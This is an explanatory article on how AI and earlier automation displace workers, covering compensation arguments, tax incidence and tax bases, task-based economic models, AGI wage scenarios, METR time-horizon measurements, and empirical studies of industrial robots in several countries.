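# Labour displacement by AI and the taxation and distribution of automation's gains

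## The argument and the ideas it uses

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. It has gone on for more than two centuries, from spinning machines and tractors to industrial robots and office computers. It now includes artificial intelligence (AI), software that can write, program, read documents and answer customers. Labour displacement is the loss of work, hours or hiring that automation causes. Economists have argued about it since the early nineteenth century, when the Luddites, English textile workers, broke the machines that competed with them. For most of that time the dispute was about whether there would be enough jobs. With AI, it has become just as much about who receives the income from automation, how governments tax it, and what anybody owes to people whose work has lost its value.

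In a 2015 online question session, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote that if machines produce everything people need, "the outcome will depend on how things are distributed". Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models, took much the same position in a policy framework about its own industry. It treats growth as the easier problem and the wide sharing of gains as the central one.

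Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Automation raises total output.
2. The gains go first to the owners of the machines and software and to some workers, while other workers lose.
3. Nothing compensates the losers automatically.
4. Governments could compensate them, through taxes and transfers (payments such as benefits), at a tolerable cost.
5. So whether people in general benefit from automation depends on policy.

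The first three steps are empirical, and data could in principle settle them. The fourth depends partly on how much output a tax destroys, which is also empirical, and partly on a value judgment about how much loss is tolerable. Somebody can accept all five lines and still think that governments should leave the losers to manage. The claim that governments should share the gains requires a further moral premise, which advocates often leave unsaid: either that the losers have some claim on the winners, or that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

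### Could compensate, and do compensate

Much of the argument depends on the word "could". In a hypothetical economy of three people, Ana owns a translation agency, Ben edits difficult texts for it, and Carla translates routine ones. Ana buys software that does most of Carla's work. Ben now checks the software's drafts, gets through more texts and earns more. Carla keeps a few hours of work a week.

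| Yearly income | Before the software | With the software | With the software and a payment to Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100,000 | $150,000 | $125,000 |
| Ben | $60,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Carla | $40,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |

Total income rises by a fifth whether or not Ana pays Carla anything. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. The software alone doesn't qualify because it leaves Carla $25,000 worse off, but it would if Ana also paid her that amount.

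In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, which Feldman describes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*. A change counts as desirable if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they ever do. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, a change that harmed English landowners and helped people who bought bread. He wrote that whether the landlords should actually be compensated was "a political question". Ana's software passes this test on the day she installs it, even though Carla still has $15,000. The test also has a technical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change yields more of one good and less of another, the test can approve both the change and its reversal.

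Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, think that economists should explain how everyone can gain from technology, not just say that it is possible. In their account, a worker in Carla's position is rational to resist the software. They add that where workers hold most of the votes, innovators have a selfish reason to support redistribution.

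Moving money also has a cost, because taxes discourage some work and investment. Getting one dollar to Carla may therefore cost Ana and Ben more than a dollar. Together they have gained $65,000 and she has lost $25,000, so full compensation is possible as long as each dollar that reaches her costs them less than $2.60. Above that, fully compensating Carla would leave Ana or Ben worse off than they started. In that case, Korinek and Stiglitz hesitate to call the change an innovation at all.

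### Where people get off

AI may not raise output by much. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe two ways its effect could be small: public resistance could slow its spread, or AI could replace earlier inventions as a source of growth without making growth any faster. There would then be little to share out and few new losers to compensate. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the capacity to produce could rise and people could still get poorer because markets work badly. They point to the farming improvements of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Crop prices collapsed, farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what city factories made, so urban workers suffered too. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one reading of the Great Depression and do not insist that AI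 will have similar effects.

One objection to the claim that many workers lose depends on the labour share, the part of national income paid as wages, salaries and benefits. If a café has $300,000 a year left after paying for supplies, and $180,000 of that goes to staff, its labour share is 60 percent. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Tabarrok 2026) argues that a smaller share of a much larger economy can be more money, so a falling labour share does not prove, as people often assume, that workers are getting poorer. Suppose that without AI the economy would grow by 2 percent a year and workers would receive 60 percent of it. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, the economy after ten years is about 34 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and workers as a group lose only if the labour share falls below about 45 percent. With 10 percent growth, they lose only if it falls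 below about 28 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, and it means that the speed of growth matters as much as the split. It is less reassuring about Carla. In her economy the labour share fell from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. Had the software raised total income to $280,000, that 37.5 percent would have been $105,000, more than Ben and Carla earned together at the start, but Ben could be earning $90,000 of it and Carla the same $15,000. Tabarrok grants this, and expects that particular occupations could lose heavily even where labour as a whole does not. Denying that there are any serious losers requires a different claim, such as the possibility Dynan and colleagues mention, that AI will help workers outside the top fifth of incomes more than those inside it.

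Others think compensation comes without new legislation, as goods get cheaper and new jobs appear. Bastani and Waldenström (2024) point out in *AI, Automation and Taxation* that faster growth also lets governments spend more on services and transfers without raising tax rates. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that the Industrial Revolution may have ended this way, with higher wages for almost everyone. But they credit much of that to public education, which factory owners had reason to support because they needed skilled workers, whereas owners of sufficiently capable machines may not need them.

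The same two economists observe that compensation would be automatic in an ideal market. People would buy insurance against their skills becoming worthless before they knew whether they would turn out to be Ana or Carla, and the winners would later pay the losers under the contract. Nobody sells such insurance, because it is hard to write a contract about something that hasn't been invented yet, and by the time the danger is visible the premium is high.

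An example from the economist Steven Landsburg also bears on the moral premise. He asks whether you owe your local pharmacist anything when you start buying your shampoo more cheaply online. Landsburg used the example to argue against compensating workers who lose their jobs to free trade, a position that Levine, in *on shared responsibility for private loss*, places in the libertarian tradition of Robert Nozick. Most people would say that they owe the pharmacist nothing, and if they are right, it is not obvious why Ana owes Carla anything. One answer, from the insurance argument, is that both women would have agreed in advance to a payment to Carla. But the pharmacist could say the same, so the reply probably has to rely on scale, because the collapse of a whole occupation, unlike the loss of one customer, is not an ordinary risk of trade.

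### What the cost depends on

People who reject the remaining claim, that the cost is tolerable, expect that taxes large enough to compensate the losers would discourage the investment or work that produces the gains. Bastani and Waldenström, for example, warn that very progressive taxes and a universal basic income could weaken both growth and the incentive to work. How far this is true depends a good deal on what governments tax, so economists distinguish between two kinds of profit.

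A normal return is the profit just large enough to make an investment worth undertaking. Economists use "rent" to mean any profit above that, not payments to a landlord. Say the café owner put $600,000 into her business and could earn 8 percent a year on an equally risky investment elsewhere. Her normal return is $48,000 a year. If she makes $120,000 because hers is the only café inside a busy hospital, the other $72,000 is rent. A tax that takes half the rent leaves her with $84,000, so she stays open. If a tax left her with less than $48,000, she would move her money elsewhere.

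Toder (2025), in *The incidence of the corporate tax*, explains that rent in large companies comes mostly from things competitors cannot easily copy, such as patents, know-how and a well-known brand. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect AI to create more rent through unique datasets and monopoly positions, though they admit that rent is hard to distinguish from normal returns in practice. The Tax Foundation, a US research group that judges taxes largely by their effect on growth, is more sceptical. Its *Supernormal Returns* argues that what looks like rent is often the reward for a risky venture that succeeded, and that taxing it can discourage future ventures.

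Tax incidence refers to who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who sends in the payment. Suppose a café pays a barista $800 a week and the government charges every employer in the country $50 a week per worker. The café sends in the money, but employers cut staff more readily than most people give up working, so the barista's wage gradually falls towards $750. Toder reports that most economists accept this account of a general payroll tax. If the government charges only cafés, baristas can leave for jobs in shops, so the café's owner or customers bear the tax instead.

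Shareholders bear most of a tax on company profits, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Who bears the burden of the corporate income tax?*, but some of them respond by moving their money abroad, which leaves workers at home with less equipment and lower pay. The centre assigns 80 percent of the burden to investment income and 20 percent to wages. An AI company may similarly pass on part of a levy to its customers through higher prices.

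Governments also choose a tax base, which is what they measure to set the bill. For example, a bookkeeper might earn $60,000 in wages and $2,000 in dividends, spend $50,000, save $12,000, and own a house and savings worth $300,000. Leaving deductions aside, an income tax applies to her $62,000 of income. A consumption tax, such as a sales tax, applies to the $50,000 she spends, and a wealth tax applies to the $300,000 every year. A profits tax applies to the companies whose shares she owns, before they pay her dividends, so she does not pay it directly.

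The choice of what to tax matters more once automation arrives. If software halves a worker's wages and she keeps up her spending by drawing on savings, she pays much less income tax but almost as much consumption tax. The software company's founder might see her shares rise by $10 million in a year, sell none of them, and spend $200,000. An ordinary income tax doesn't apply to the gain until she sells, and a consumption tax applies only to the $200,000. A wealth tax applies to her whole holding, provided that someone can value a private company.

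### Displacement and unemployment

Unemployment statistics count people who have no job and are looking for one. Displacement is broader and can continue for years without changing the unemployment rate.

A call centre with 100 staff might lose 15 a year to ordinary turnover. If it installs an AI system and stops replacing them, it will have 70 staff after two years without dismissing anyone. The people it would have hired may stay in education or take lower-paid shop work. Human resources executives report seeing AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hires, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. Anthropic makes the related point that people can keep their jobs while their pay, security and quality of work get worse.

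Even among people who lose their jobs outright, most are not counted as unemployed when surveyed later. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Worker Displacement* (2026), counted 3.3 million people who were displaced between 2023 and 2025, for any reason, from jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, though that figure doesn't show whether their new jobs paid as well. The bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* reports that about one in six of the men and one in seven of the women had left the labour force, so they were not counted as unemployed either.

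The US labour share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, as Popular Information reported in *A new low for American workers*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) data put it lower still in the third quarter. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, so the decline began long before today's AI, and AI cannot be its only cause. SIEPR judges the effect of AI on total employment to be small so far, but young people in the occupations most exposed to AI have been faring worse. Wenger (2026) estimates in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* that taxes on labour supply about two-thirds of US federal revenue, so a fall in wages would shrink the revenue that would have to fund any compensation. Policy proposals have begun to appear, including a tax on AI tokens, the units of text that models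 process, which Osmonbekov (2026) described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

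## How automation changes the demand for workers

In the example of Ana's translation agency, one piece of software reduced demand for Carla's work and increased demand for Ben's. Economists explain both outcomes with a task model, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale developed the best-known version and later used it to study industrial robots.

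### Three effects on the demand for labour

Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, such as driving, welding and bookkeeping, and buyers spend the same amount on each. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever cost less. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour costs the firm $3 an invoice. The firm will switch to software that costs $2.90 an invoice but not to software that costs $3.10. If people do 65 of the 100 tasks, the labour share is 65 percent.

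Suppose an invention makes machines cheaper than workers for five more tasks. The labour share drops to 60 percent, and the workers who did those five tasks have to compete for the 60 that remain. This is the displacement effect, and by itself it lowers wages.

Automation can also raise demand for workers, through the productivity effect. When it makes some goods cheaper, buyers spend part of what they save on things that people still make. Demand for the workers who make them then rises, unless the people who lost their jobs cut their spending so sharply that other firms lose customers.

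Cheaper goods can raise wages, but in this economy they don't restore the labour share. Restoring it requires the reinstatement effect, the rise in demand for workers when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Maintaining websites and operating MRI scanners, for example, are tasks that nobody did in 1950. If five new tasks like these replace five that machines were doing, people again do 65 of the 100 tasks, and the labour share returns to 65 percent.

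Machines also improve at work they already do. When a farmer replaces an old combine harvester with a faster one, output rises and few farmhands lose work, because most of them left long ago. The main risk to wages comes from inventions that move tasks from people to machines.

Acemoglu and Restrepo give a reason to expect reinstatement to keep pace with displacement. Automation that lowers wages makes people cheaper to employ, so inventors gain less from replacing them and more from creating new tasks for them. The argument assumes that people are better than machines at new tasks at first. That assumption was fairly safe for looms and robots, which engineers had to design for each job, but it is weaker for AI that can learn a new task from written instructions.

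### Why mediocre machines can be worse for wages

Whether wages rise depends on which effect is larger. In the simplest case, the average wage, including benefits, equals the labour share times output per worker.

| | Output per worker | Labour share | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100,000 | 65% | $65,000 |
| Output rises 3% | $103,000 | 60% | $61,800 |
| Output rises 8.3% | $108,333 | 60% | $65,000 |
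| Output rises 12% | $112,000 | 60% | $67,200 |

If the labour share falls from 0.65 to 0.60, output per worker has to rise by more than 8.3 percent for the average wage to rise, because 0.65 divided by 0.60 is 1.083. A 3 percent rise in output per worker would leave the average wage about 5 percent lower, and a 12 percent rise would leave it about 3 percent higher.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just cheap enough for firms to adopt but adds little to output. Supermarket self-checkouts and automated telephone menus are standard examples. If a clerk costs $3 an invoice, software that costs $2.90 displaces the clerk as completely as software that costs 30 cents, but it saves the firm only 10 cents an invoice, which leaves very little extra income to spend on other people's work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds the same effect in a model of advanced AI,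 where wages can fall when automating a task raises productivity only slightly.

The cost saving must be large to keep wages from falling. In the 100-task economy, with the number of workers and machines held fixed, automating five tasks raises output by roughly 5 percent times the natural logarithm of the cost of using people divided by the cost of using machines. If machines do the five tasks at half the cost, output rises by about 3.5 percent and the average wage falls by more than 4 percent. For the wage to stay the same, machines must do those tasks for about a fifth of what people cost. Over a longer period, firms also invest in more machines, which increases output per worker further and can raise wages again. Still, Tabarrok's point that workers can do well out of a smaller share of a much larger economy depends on AI being far cheaper or better than the people it replaces.

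### Cheaper products and the number of jobs

The number of jobs in a single occupation depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

Suppose a town's bookkeepers serve 1,000 small businesses, spend ten hours a year on each, and charge $50 an hour. They sell 10,000 hours of work a year. Software then halves the time each client needs, and the bookkeepers pass on the whole saving, so each client's yearly bill falls from $500 to $250.

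| Elasticity of demand | Clients at the new price | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,410 | about 7,070 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | about 2,830 | about 14,140 |

The occupation shrinks if the price elasticity of demand is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, but only when wages make up the entire price and customers receive the entire saving. If wages are half the price, halving the hours cuts the price by only a quarter, and the elasticity has to be about 2.4 to keep everybody employed. If the bookkeepers' employer keeps the bill at $500 and takes the saving as profit, the number of clients stays the same and half the hours of work disappear.

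Elasticity also changes over time. The economist James Bessen found that nineteenth-century American mills automated 98 percent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose. Cloth had been so expensive that people bought far more of it as the price dropped. Later, when most households had all the clothes they wanted, further price cuts added few sales, and textile employment fell. Bookkeeping may already be near that point, since a business needs only one set of accounts, whereas people would probably want many more computer programs if they were cheap enough.

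### Which part of the job goes

Most occupations combine several tasks, and automation usually takes over only some of them. The effect on pay depends on how much skill the remaining tasks require, according to *Expertise* (2025), by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. London taxi drivers once had to memorise thousands of streets. Satellite navigation now does that part of the job, so many more people can drive for a living, and experienced drivers' knowledge is worth less. By contrast, software that adds up columns of figures takes over work that almost anyone could do. The accounts clerk's remaining tasks require training, so fewer people qualify for the job and those who do can earn more.

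Autor and Thompson tested how automation affects pay and employment, using four decades of changes in American occupations. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations where automation removed the easier tasks, such as accounting clerks. The opposite happened where it removed the expert tasks, as it did for inventory clerks, even though both occupations involved a lot of routine work. Measuring only wages or only employment can therefore easily make a loss look like a gain.

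The demand for workers also depends on how much of their job the technology covers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast a customer service chatbot, which affects nearly everything an agent does, with a system that files expense reports and frees an employee for other work. They used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to identify which firms had adopted AI and for what, then scored how closely those uses matched each occupation's tasks. An occupation's share of the firm's staff fell by about 14 percent when the average match was one standard deviation higher, and rose by 8 percent when the average stayed the same but the match was one standard deviation more uneven across tasks.

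Firms that adopted AI also grew faster. When Hampole and colleagues include that growth, the most exposed occupations end up with a slightly larger share of total employment, while less exposed ones such as food preparation lose share because their employers rarely use AI. Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers base their estimates on the growth of AI staff at the other companies from which each firm usually hires. This works only if those companies' AI hiring affects the firm only through its own AI adoption, which is hard to verify. The data also mostly predate generative AI, which can do more of the tasks in many jobs than earlier systems could.

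### When AI can do nearly every task

So far, displaced workers have had other tasks to move to. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models workers for whom AI is a perfect substitute. These workers can't charge more than AI costs for the same job, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper, even while total output rises. Wages grow in line with output for nurses, managers and others whom AI helps but doesn't replace, and the engineers who build AI do even better. The model probably exaggerates the long-run gap between these groups, because it fixes the number of workers of each type and so doesn't let a translator retrain as a nurse.

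*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages if AI eventually can perform every task people can (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines take over the simpler ones first. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, workers can keep moving to those tasks, and wages can rise forever. If human ability has an upper limit, wages collapse when machines reach it. The scenarios include business as usual, in which machines never reach the limit, and two versions of AGI, in which they reach it after 20 years or after five. Wages can fall well before machines reach the limit if automation displaces workers faster than new investment creates work for them.

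Restrepo studies the end of this process, assuming that AI can do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power and that available computing power keeps growing. An hour of human work is then worth the computing it saves. If replacing a paralegal for an hour would use computing that could otherwise produce $20 worth of goods, no employer will pay her more than $20.

When AI does some of every kind of work, the whole economy fits in one line:

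Output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the stock of computing power, H is the amount of computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. Total wages are A × H, and the labour share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). If Q equals H, workers receive 50 percent of all income. If Q grows to nine times H, they receive 10 percent, and at 99 times H they receive 1 percent. Total wages are the same in all three cases, because all the growth in income goes to the owners of computing power.

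Computers could one day have far more computing power than all human brains combined, but that may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. He puts their current total at 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate. Eight billion brains would perform at least 80,000 times as many, though automating many jobs may take much less computing than a whole brain performs.

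In this model, wages don't follow the price of computing down to almost nothing, because another unit of computing produces the same amount of goods however many chips there are. Better algorithms don't necessarily hurt workers either. If they halve the computing needed for every job, each unit of computing also produces twice as much, and the two changes cancel out. A worker loses when algorithms improve at her job faster than at other jobs, much like the replaceable workers in Jackson and Kanik.

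Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a separate zone and kept using the old methods, they would produce at least what they used to earn. In an efficient economy, the move couldn't raise total output, so these workers must already be contributing at least that much in the main economy.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, are much less sure that workers gain. They point out that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation by computers, and that moving from today's partial automation to full automation is a different comparison. The people in the separate zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails for wages if such resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand their supply.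 The result also concerns total wages, so Carla could still lose heavily.

The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh and the wage gain in Restrepo are less contradictory than they sound, because wages could rise for years, drop when machines can do the last tasks, and still end higher than they began. Restrepo's model includes such a drop. The people who do the last essential task in a profession are scarce and well paid until AI can do it, and then they lose that premium.

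Wages change more smoothly if computing power is the main constraint on automation. Firms then automate each task only when they have enough computing power to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise throughout, though pay dips temporarily in some lines of work. If computing power is plentiful but better algorithms are lacking, some workers get sudden raises and others sudden pay cuts. Thompson and colleagues expect the main constraint to vary by job.

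### Work that might stay with people

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy. Supplementary work, for which he suggests hospitality, crafts and even academic economics, is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human because the computing is more useful elsewhere. Restrepo calls this only a possibility, though Fortune (2026) reported it as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Even where work stays human, pay doesn't keep rising. If the computing to replace a hotel receptionist costs $15 an hour, the hotel keeps her only as long as she earns less than that.

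Workers would fare better if only people could do some of the bottleneck work. By Restrepo's definition, if the supply of bottleneck work can't grow with the economy, its price must rise without limit, and the wages of the people who do it would rise too. William Baumol described a mild version of this effect in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, yet musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's, because otherwise they would take other jobs.

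Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. Spectators pay to watch human effort, so a faster machine would not be a substitute. Restrepo doubts that many services are like this. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI had the skills of the world's best, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He may well be right about therapy and medicine, where people mostly want to get better. His argument is weaker for sport, live music and perhaps the care of small children. If people spend a steady fraction of their growing incomes on services they want from humans, the labour share settles above zero. Thompson and colleagues add that people shift their spending towards health care, entertainment and education as they get richer, though nobody knows how much of that spending would still go to humans.

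Cost could also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also doubt that computing power can keep growing as it has, because performance per dollar has been improving more slowly and chipmakers are nearing the atomic limit on how small parts can be.

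### How fast AI is becoming able to do more tasks

The most widely cited measure of this comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time a human takes, and that a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

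*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to the chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

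The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's published analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

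A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't make ten times as many jobs automatable. Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. Some work is also worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, and a 50 percent success rate is far too low for a payroll department. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation either, because an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

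Unlike most jobs, the test tasks also come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of the company or its customers. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, which requires more judgment, its staff found none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

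*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on METR's chart, with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Both companies' figures come from research work, which is unusually messy, so the gap may be smaller for routine work such as processing invoices.

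Even a perfect measure of what AI can do would not show how much it costs to use or how customers would respond. An AI that can write a program that would take a person a week could put programmers out of work, but firms could instead hire more programmers if cheap software attracts enough new buyers.

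## What earlier automation did to jobs and wages

Industrial robots are reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator. Economists have studied them more closely than almost any other kind of automation. Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers, and western Europe added 1.6.

### Robots in American local labour markets

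Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They had robot counts for whole industries but not for each zone, so they estimated a zone's exposure from its mix of jobs:

Exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the zone's jobs × the robots it added per thousand workers)

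Suppose 10 percent of a zone's jobs are in car factories, and carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers while no other industry adds any. The zone's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers. A zone with 1 percent of its jobs in car factories has an exposure of 0.2. The real measure also subtracts the robots an industry would have added just by growing.

A carmaker might buy robots because its American workers had won higher wages, or delay buying them because of a recession in Detroit, and either would distort the comparison. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the robots that each industry added in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them, since those purchases reflect what the technology could do more than conditions in Detroit. They took each zone's mix of industries from 1970, before robots could have altered it, and checked that the zones most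 exposed later had not already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990. This is a version of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with that in a similar unaffected group.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of three people, and many of the other losses were in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Ordinary machinery and computers had no such negative effect, which fits the task model's distinction between machines that take over tasks and other investment. Even people with postgraduate degrees did not gain in the exposed zones.

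These comparisons between places can't show a benefit that every place shares. If robots make cars cheaper across the country, people in exposed and unexposed zones both gain, and the difference between them stays the same. To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo added a model of trade between zones in which households everywhere share the profits from robots. In this model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, lowers wages by 0.42 percent, and raises income from capital by 1.87 percent.

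The national figures depend on more assumptions than the local ones, and Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about them. One assumption is that robots cut costs by 30 percent, far less than the saving needed to keep wages steady in the 100-task economy, so these robots would be expected to lower wages. Extending the data to 2014 makes the employment loss about 40 percent smaller and the wage loss about 40 percent larger, perhaps because lower pay eventually led employers to hire again. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that two other MIT economists later used these results to calculate that the best tax on robots would be 1 to 3.7 percent of their value.

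### Fewer factory jobs, more service jobs

Robots appear to have had little effect on total employment in Germany, even though it had many more robots per worker than the United States. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014. They estimated that each robot eliminated 1.7 manufacturing jobs and added about 2 jobs elsewhere.

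The German estimates have wide margins of error. Districts with similar industries go through the same booms and slumps, so the 402 districts are not 402 independent observations. When Dauth and colleagues allow for this, neither the manufacturing loss nor the gain elsewhere is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level. Acemoglu and Restrepo made a similar correction to the American results, which changed little. The German study is better evidence against a large overall loss of jobs than for the claim that gains elsewhere exactly offset the loss in manufacturing.

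Most of the new jobs were in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. Dauth and colleagues note that some of them may be old factory jobs with a new employer, because German companies were contracting out more work in those years.

Existing manufacturing workers became more likely to stay at their plant, often in a better job. Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. More young people also went to university. Manufacturing workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings, and such losses can last for years. Manufacturing job losses were concentrated in districts with weaker unions, so labour market institutions may explain part of the difference from the United States.

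### Growing firms and shrinking rivals

Studies of individual companies usually find that those that buy robots hire more people. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but they employed a fifth of the workforce. Total hours worked grew about 11 percent more at these firms than at similar firms that didn't buy robots. Robots may not have caused all of that growth, since firms that expect to expand are more likely to buy them.

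In French manufacturing, a firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent when robot adoption among its competitors rose by 10 percentage points. Across the sector, growth at firms that adopted robots raised employment by 0.7 percent and losses at competing firms lowered it by 3.9 percent, a net fall of 3.2 percent. The estimate for competitors is imprecise, though, and the smallest loss within its margin of error would be roughly offset by the gains.

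Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found a similar pattern in Spain, where robots led to about 10 percent more jobs at the firms that adopted them. *Robots and firms*, a VoxEU summary of the Spanish research, reports that firms without robots lose 10 percent of their jobs when robot users' share of an industry's sales rises from zero to half. *Robots and Work*, a study of American plants from 2010 to 2022, estimates that employment grew by 15 percent at plants with robots and fell at the others, with a negligible effect on whole industries.

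A hypothetical town with two furniture factories shows how these results fit together.

| Jobs | Before robots | After, if services grow | After, if services shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory that buys robots | 400 | 440 | 440 |
| Rival factory | 600 | 530 | 530 |
| Services | 2,000 | 2,030 | 1,970 |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,940 |

Looking only at the first factory suggests that robots create jobs, even though there are 30 fewer furniture workers overall. The effect on the town also depends on services, which grow if the successful factory hires local IT and cleaning firms, as may have happened in Germany, and shrink if laid-off workers stop going to restaurants, as seems to have happened in American commuting zones. The town's total also leaves out the gain to people elsewhere who now pay less for a table.

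Averages for firms and towns also hide differences between workers. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed individuals through Dutch tax records from 2009 to 2020. After their employer adopted robots, people whose tasks robots could do earned 5.4 percent less an hour, and their colleagues earned 3.4 percent more. Much of this gap comes from the kinds of people the firms employed. Comparing each worker's pay only with their own earlier pay reduces the effects to a 1 percent loss and a 1.5 percent gain. These changes are small, but they cover only people who still had a job, and workers in replaceable tasks became less likely to have one.

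In a survey of automation research, Restrepo finds wide qualitative support for the displacement effect. The support is qualitative because the studies agree much more on which workers lose than on how many jobs disappear.

### How much of American wage inequality is due to automation

Robots are only a small part of the automation since 1980, which also includes office software and computer-controlled machine tools. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure the combined effect. They divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and birthplace, and estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines had taken over, which they called task displacement. A group's task displacement is high if many of its members did routine work in 1980 in industries whose labour share later fell. Task displacement accounts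 for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in relative wages between these groups from 1980 to 2016.

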